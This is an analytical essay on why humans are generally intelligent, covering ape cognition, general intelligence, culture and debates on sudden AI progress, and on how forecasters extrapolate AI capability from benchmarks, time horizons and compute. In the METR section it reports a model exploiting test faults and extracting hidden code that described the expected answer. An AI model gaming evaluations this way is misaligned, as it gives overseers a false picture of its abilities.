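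Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies, apes' scores on these social tasks did not differ significantly between human and ape partners. They also found that shy apes did no worse on the social tasks than bold ones. These findings answer the worry that the apes were uncomfortable with people, but not the one about upbringing. Dogs offer some support for both sides. They do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, so the two kinds of skill can evolve separately. But dogs also live with people, and their social skill has not led to anything like human culture.

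### General intelligence in other animals

Even if people have special social skills, they may share a general capacity with other animals. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews studies that looked for a *g* factor in animals, as psychologists do in people. In one study, 56 mice took learning tests that included navigating mazes and telling odours apart. A single factor accounted for 38% of the differences in their scores. If that figure comes from five tests, the average correlation was at most about 0.22, so the factor was fairly weak. But in other studies, mice with high scores on such a factor also had better working memory and were better at reasoning by elimination.

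Results conflict on whether chimpanzees have a general factor of intelligence. Herrmann's group reanalysed its data in 2010 and found separate factors rather than a single one, in both chimpanzees and children. In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees 13 similar tasks and found a general factor. Genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in it, and the results were stable when 86 of the chimpanzees took the tests again two years later. Burkart and colleagues think part of the disagreement is statistical, because Herrmann's group had assigned the tasks to domains in advance.

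Comparisons between species also provide evidence. One analysis of 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of task found that some groups, especially the great apes, did better across the tasks, and that these groups tended to have larger brains. If mice, monkeys and apes all have some general intelligence, people can't differ from them just by having it. People might have much more of it, or might use it on knowledge that other animals never receive.

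Several commentators doubt that the correlations reveal a general ability. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch point out that harmful mutations could damage many separate abilities at once. A mouse with more mutations would do worse on every test, even if its mind consisted entirely of modules. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". These objections are as strong as the similar ones to Spearman's explanation of human test scores. The working-memory results are better evidence than the correlations, but they could also reflect healthier brains, which could improve both memory and reasoning.

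Burkart and colleagues explain general intelligence partly through social learning. A large brain uses a lot of energy and takes a long time to mature, and an animal that learns alone may never discover skills that make up for these disadvantages. A young animal that copies its elders acquires skills that have already helped them survive. Natural selection would therefore favour larger brains mainly in species whose young can learn from others. In an analysis of 62 primate species, those that innovated more also used more tools and learned more from one another, as this theory predicts, but the correlation does not show which came first.

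Octopuses are a possible counterexample. Andrew Buskell and Marta Halina observe that octopuses solve problems well although they rarely meet except to mate. So animals can apparently evolve flexible intelligence without much social learning. But whatever an octopus discovers is usually lost when it dies, so its offspring can't build on it.

### Christiano's reply

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputes the inference from ape evolution to AI. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection favoured finding food and mates rather than technological skill. A simple change might have made them much better at science, but a chimpanzee slightly better at science would not have had more offspring. Natural selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that will benefit the whole group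 generations later.

On this account, human abilities rose quickly because evolution had left easy improvements unused. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should find these improvements early and make steadier progress. Similarly, the flavour of tomatoes may change abruptly between varieties if a grower selects only for size, but it will probably improve more gradually if the grower tastes every crop.

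Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument can reply that natural selection did not favour human ancestors for doing physics either. People can do physics because selection for other tasks produced a broader ability. AI training may be similar. Developers train models to predict text or solve set problems, and nobody knows how to specify a general way of learning directly, but a change in design could unexpectedly allow training to produce one.

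Christiano's argument is still a good reason not to treat evolution as a forecast for AI. It implies that overall usefulness should rise fairly smoothly, but allows particular abilities to appear suddenly. The rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 fits either position, because developers may have made a general advance or may have begun to work on a skill they had neglected.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on tools and culture

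Hanson and Yudkowsky began a long public debate about sudden AI progress in late 2008. Hanson thinks ability comes mostly from a large stock of small tools and pieces of knowledge, and that people got ahead of other apes because they could share these and add to them. If he is right, there was no single improvement in the human brain that an AI project could match with one clever idea. AI would improve as many companies invented tools and copied one another's, much as the rest of the economy improves.

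Yudkowsky's first main answer is that a few powerful methods can replace many special tools, as he argued when AlphaGo Zero outplayed its more complicated predecessor. His second is that an AI system could use what it learned to improve its own software, and the improved system could then do so again. Farming, science and computers made people more productive, but people could not use those gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

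He compares this to a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The outcome depends on $k$, the average number of further splits that each split causes. For AI, suppose that each improvement lets the system make another that is $k$ times as large. If $k$ is 0.5, the improvements never add up to more than twice the first, but if $k$ is 1.1, the fiftieth improvement is more than 100 times as large as the first.

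A common reason to expect a low $k$ is that easy discoveries run out, so each further gain takes far more work than the last. Yudkowsky replies that evolution did not slow down like this, since getting from *Homo erectus* to modern people did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits the comparison is "incredibly oversimplified". Fossils and stone tools also reveal little about thought, so it is hard to say how much ability each stage added.

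The argument about self-improvement may be sound, but the comparison between humans and other apes gives it little support. No ape redesigned its own brain, so human evolution contains no example of the process Yudkowsky expects in AI. To estimate $k$, researchers have to study how AI systems contribute to AI research.

### Whether AI has already had its cultural jump

If culture explains most of the gap between people and chimpanzees, AI has already received much of the benefit. A language model learns from what people wrote down, so it does not have to repeat thousands of generations of discovery. This may be one reason models became capable so quickly, but it would also mean that the same jump can't happen again. A model trained on every paper about Alzheimer's disease may have more knowledge of it than any doctor, but the papers do not contain a cure. Somebody has to run experiments to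 find one, and a faster model would not make patients respond to treatment any sooner.

AI has not quite exhausted what it can learn from human knowledge. People have never written down much of what they can do, such as how a nurse notices that a patient is getting worse. The literature may also contain the facts needed for discoveries that nobody has made, because those facts are in different fields and no person can read more than a tiny part of what others have written. A system that could connect them would gain a great deal from existing knowledge. But it would need the ability that the juror showed when she connected the witness's story with the phases of the moon, and training on more text may not be enough to provide it.

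Faster sharing could also start another jump, because developers can copy a trained system exactly. In the invented example above, knowledge took 2,000 generations to grow 20,000-fold. If each generation of AI agents took a week to learn something, test it and pass it on, 2,000 generations would take about 38 years. If each took a day, they would take about five and a half years. This assumes that agents could add as much knowledge in a day or a week as people do in a generation, which is unlikely for anything that requires slow experiments. It is more plausible in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check a result at once.

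One obstacle is that today's models usually do not retain what they learn from one task to the next, so they can draw on the knowledge humans have accumulated but add little to it. If developers found a reliable way for deployed agents to keep and share new skills, AI might cross a threshold like the one that human ancestors seem to have crossed. Progress might then speed up sharply even if no single agent became much more intelligent.

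### Evidence that could decide

Researchers can't raise children without culture to see what they would achieve alone, but they could follow children and apes over several years and repeatedly test them on physical problems that nobody had taught them to solve. If children pulled ahead at the same age in very different societies, even on problems that have little to do with what their society teaches, this would support the idea that humans have a better general capacity. Culture would be the better explanation if children pulled ahead only where they had received instruction.

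AI experiments could distinguish between the explanations more clearly. Researchers could train a series of models of increasing size on the same text and measure how quickly each learned tasks unlike anything in it. A sudden improvement at some size would support the idea that a small change can produce a large gain. The researchers would need to score partial success, because steady progress can look sudden when only complete success counts. For example, raising a system's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing a ten-step task from 35% to 90%.

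Researchers could test the effect of culture by keeping the model fixed and letting many generations of agents pass on notes and programs. A second set of agents would get the same total computing time, but each generation would start without anything from the one before. If the first set kept improving and solved problems that the second never did, accumulated knowledge would be responsible, since the model had not changed.

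Another experiment would test whether a model can go beyond the culture it learned from. Researchers could train one only on texts from before 1905, give it the experimental results that were then puzzling physicists, and see whether it arrived at special relativity. Far less text survives from that period than developers use today, so a failure might only mean that the model had too little training data. A success would be more informative, provided no later physics had slipped into the data.

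## What each view implies for forecasts of AI capability

Nobody has run these experiments yet, so forecasters have to estimate when AI will match people from trends in what it can already do. Which trend to follow depends partly on why people can do so many things. If one general capacity explains human range, and AI models have something similar, forecasters can measure it on a single scale and extend the trend. If people rely on many separate abilities, each ability needs its own forecast, and AI will match people only once it reaches human level in the last of them. If human range comes from groups and culture, forecasters need to estimate how many AI agents there will be, what they will cost and how well they will work together.

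### One scale for models and tests

The best-known single scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. A simple average of scores would not work, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI instead gives each model a capability $\theta$ and each benchmark a difficulty $d$, and assumes that the model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

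$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}}$$

Here $a$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If $a$ is 0.1 for two benchmarks with difficulties of 130 and 150, a model with a capability of 140 should score 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. In practice, only the scores are known at the start, so a computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that fit them best.

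This makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model scored 60% on an old test and a new model scored 60% on a new test. If a third model took both tests and scored 90% on the old one and 20% on the new one, the new test must be harder, so the new model is more capable.

Epoch AI's capability scale uses arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, set at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. According to Epoch AI, leading models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a rate of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards.

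To extend this line, a forecaster must choose its shape. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. The slowest-growing was a straight line, and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. For the index, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, but several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well. These curves give similar forecasts for the next few months but very different ones for 2030.

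Progress also accelerated on a measure of mathematics and on one of programming and related work. It did not accelerate on a set of unusual programming tasks in which models had only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI points out that the measures on which progress accelerated consist largely of problems whose answers a computer can check, which makes them easy to train for. If models had one general ability that had begun to grow faster, progress on the unusual tasks should have accelerated too. But there was only about a year of data on those tasks from before the reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

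The index also has no score that represents human level. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy and can only guess at graduate-level science questions, whereas many models have been good at the science and bad at the puzzles. No single score would fit people's results on both. Extending the line from Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026, gives a score of 180 in about September 2027, but nobody can say which human jobs a model with that score could do.

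### Time horizons in different fields

METR measures something easier to interpret, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do most of its hundred or so tasks and times them, has a model attempt each task six times, and fits a curve to how the model's success falls as tasks get longer. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

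$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is typically about 0.6. A model with a horizon of two hours has a 35% chance of completing a four-hour task. It reaches 80% only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes, so the choice of success rate changes the horizon about fivefold.

Tasks of similar length can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

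Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons in other fields from existing benchmarks and, for self-driving, from data on Tesla cars. Models have improved since, but the comparison still shows how much time horizons can differ between fields.

| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
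|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | About 50 to 200 minutes, or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | About the same |
| Self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |

A tenfold improvement takes 13 months at one doubling every four months, and five and a half years at one every 20 months. METR concludes that the date at which AI could automate a whole field of work will probably depend on when it acquires the last skills needed. It also notes that its benchmarks barely cover the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

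The differences can be large even within office work. Epoch AI observed that AI systems could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read, but failed more than half of a set of simple computer tasks that took people about two minutes.

METR warns that the tasks behind its published chart can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. If a model completes nearly all of them, the curve falls to 50% somewhere beyond the longest task, and a few odd results can move that point a long way. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run on the same software (METR, 2026). In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR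 scored such attempts.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements and reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

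### Waiting for the slowest ability

Suppose that human-level performance requires ten abilities, and that AI will reach human level in them after 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 6 years. A forecast based on the average gives 2 years, when AI will have seven of the ten abilities. A forecast that requires all ten gives 6 years. The two forecasts use the same date for each ability and differ only in what they are predicting.

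Uncertainty pushes the later date back further. If two abilities are each equally likely to take 4 or 6 years, independently of each other, each takes 5 years on average, but the slower of the two takes 5.5 on average. If ten independent abilities each have a 95% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance that all ten will have arrived by then is only about 60%. If one underlying capacity drives all ten, they will tend to arrive together, and the chance could be as high as 95%. Forecasters who agree about each ability separately can therefore still disagree about when all of them will arrive, if they disagree about whether the abilities share a cause.

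OpenAI's agents have progressed unevenly across research tasks, so an average success rate would hide the tasks that still slow the work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training and 72% of technical questions. They succeeded in only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models, and 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users.

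Most real tasks also need several abilities at once, and weakness in any one can spoil the result. Someone who fixes a program at work has to understand a vague request, know how the rest of the system behaves and judge whether the result is good enough. This may help explain why AI agents do much worse at work than on benchmarks.

The technology writer Ramez Naam addresses the size of that gap in his critique *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using internal company data, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's benchmark are 41 times longer for Google, or roughly six hours, and 33 times longer for OpenAI, or roughly nine hours.

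OpenAI's published success rates are consistent with Naam's figure. In October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. A curve like METR's through those two points reaches 80% at about 16 minutes, though two points are too few to fit a curve reliably. Part of the gap between these figures and the benchmark estimates comes from how METR measures time. Its human testers are new to each project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave the benchmark estimates three or four times too long.

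Waiting for the slowest ability also has a weakness, because which ability is slowest can change. In March 2026 the games of ARC-AGI-3 would have been an obvious candidate, but within six months GPT-6 Astra had almost mastered them. Developers concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back, so an ability that has barely improved for years may improve quickly once they work on it. Users can also work around some missing abilities, for example by giving saved notes to agents with poor memory.

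### Copies, cost and coordination

On the cultural view, a forecaster would start with how much AI work the world can afford. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing hardware with how efficiently software uses it. They multiply three yearly rates. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms need only about a third of the computation for the same result:

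$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

They round this down to tenfold growth a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, enough to run ten billion copies of today's AI for every copy running now.

The growth in spending is the least sustainable part, because at 2.5 times a year, spending would be about 9,500 times as large after ten years. Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider what would happen if spending stopped growing. They cautiously estimate that better hardware and algorithms alone would still cut the cost of a fixed amount of AI work by three quarters each year. A job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten.

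Several bottlenecks could offset this growth. More advanced models may each need far more computing power, so the number of copies would grow slowly. Companies may use much of the new hardware for research or for generating training data, and cyber-attackers and defenders may use more of it just to keep pace with each other. High-quality training data could run out, although Genewein and colleagues think that models may be able to learn from data they generate themselves. Tasks that still need people would delay the others. Each equal step in ability may also take ten times as much effective compute as the last, in which case tenfold growth would bring only steady progress.

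The recent record looks most like this last possibility, if the index is a fair measure of ability. Effective compute has grown tenfold a year while the index has gained about 14 points a year. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and the index would rise by about 9 points a year if the same relationship held. It may not hold, because the index began rising faster in 2024 when developers started to train reasoning models, which shows that a new way of using computing power can matter as much as having more of it.

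Coordination limits what extra copies can do. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a project that must happen in sequence caps the gain from adding agents, so a tenfold increase in agents can be very valuable one year and nearly worthless two years later, unless someone finds a better way to divide the work. Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow "like a city" of people and agents, but they don't estimate how fast institutions for agents will improve, and forecasters have no established measure to extrapolate.

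OpenAI's figures show its researchers running more copies of its agents, at rising cost. The agents' work grew from half a working day to 5.7 working days per researcher per day, counting eight hours of continuous running as a working day. By mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. The median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Yet by OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, its progress since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year, only slightly faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14. Models take months to develop, so the benefit of the extra agents may not have appeared yet.

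### How definitions move the date

Two people who expect the same progress in AI can give dates for AGI that are decades apart if they define it differently. The forecasting site Metaculus runs one question about a "weakly general" AI and another about the first general AI system. The Metaculus dates are from July 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey of experts by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict.

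| Forecast | What the system has to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass a fairly easy conversation test, two exams and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | Pass a hard two-hour conversation test, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

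The condition in the last row affects the median date. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, so the median without the condition would be later than 2050.

Because the institute's definition uses the word "every", a forecast based on it depends on the ability that AI takes longest to acquire. A system that surpassed most lawyers, accountants and programmers would not qualify if it was still a mediocre diplomat. The harder Metaculus question sets a lower standard for office work but requires the system to control a robot, which the institute's definition does not. Rapid progress in robotics would therefore bring forward the Metaculus date without changing the institute's.

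The AI Futures Project, whose leaders wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a much narrower milestone, the *automated coder*, a system that could do all the programming at an AI company. The project's test is whether the company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to program. OpenAI similarly asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's members or 30% of its computing power. That is a lot to give up, but it suggests that these teams still value people more than the agents. An automated coder could arrive years before a system that met the institute's definition, because it would only need to be good at programming.

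### Faster research and slow adoption

The automated coder matters to forecasters because AI that does AI research could speed up its own improvement. The most detailed outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main results. Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index the figure was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in either judgement.

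Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs could explain much of it. He also notes that part of Anthropic's progress came from catching up with its rivals.

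Anthropic's employees gave far larger estimates in informal polls, saying that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right about their own tasks, the company as a whole could have sped up only about twofold. For example, if AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes 54% as long, which is a speed-up of about 1.85 times.

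Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, draws a more alarming conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where he writes that a simple extrapolation suggests AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year. But a doubled pace is not evidence that the pace will keep doubling. METR's estimate does not establish that each improvement lets the system make a larger one, which is what matters in Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor. The work that AI has not taken over may also be the hardest to automate. OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models. One said he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

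Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products and adopting those products, and argue that adoption is limited by how fast people and institutions can change. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Similarly, a hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system has to test it, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. On this view, AI could score highly on every benchmark and still take decades to transform the economy.

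This is compatible with a rapid rise in the Epoch index, since the index doesn't measure adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more directly with those who expect AI research to be automated soon. An AI company can avoid many of the delays that a hospital faces, because it builds the tools it uses and most of its experiments run on computers. OpenAI's researchers evidently adopted agents within months. But their work also includes judgements that no computer can check, and models are weakest at these. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review the models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

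### How each method would have done

Extrapolating the trend in a single index fails when developers change how they train models. In April 2024 the best model on the Epoch index, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 127.6. At the earlier rate of 8 points a year, the best model of August 2025 would have scored about 138, but GPT-5 scored 150. The method works well between such changes. A straight line from o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, to GPT-5 gives 162.4 for June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Some of this accuracy is luck, because a line that starts from o1, released three months after o1-mini, gives 159.6.

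Forecasts of time horizons depend just as much on the period chosen. METR (2026) found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, but since 2024 it has been closer to four months. Over two years, doubling every seven months gives an elevenfold increase, while doubling every four months gives a 64-fold increase. Forecasters who trusted the long average because it used more data would have underestimated progress on benchmarks.

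They would have been less wrong about work. According to Naam, in the original *AI 2027* scenario AI systems would by now be completing tasks of several months on a scale like METR's, more than 100 times as long as the tasks they reliably complete inside AI companies. Its writers expected some difference between benchmarks and real work, but it has turned out to be very large. Naam also finds that between June and October the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than either the scenario or an extension of METR's chart implied.

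Someone who based their forecast on the slowest-improving ability would have been right not to expect AI to replace a human worker completely by 2026. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, language models became much better at mathematics but still couldn't store long-term memories, and self-driving improved far more slowly than programming. The same caution would have led to a poor forecast for ARC-AGI-3, and it is little help in predicting what AI will be able to do before it gains the last ability.

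Forecasts based on computing power have a good record of predicting its growth. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade, so someone who extended that trend in 2016 would have correctly predicted a millionfold increase. But they could not have predicted from the trend that the result would be a program that could write software and hold a conversation.

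Predictions about how much AI speeds up research are too recent to judge properly. Zvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which looks too low beside METR's estimate for Anthropic. At OpenAI, however, progress of 16.4 points a year is about 1.17 times Epoch AI's rate for the whole field. That ratio does not isolate AI's contribution, but it gives little reason to think the doubling at Anthropic happened everywhere.
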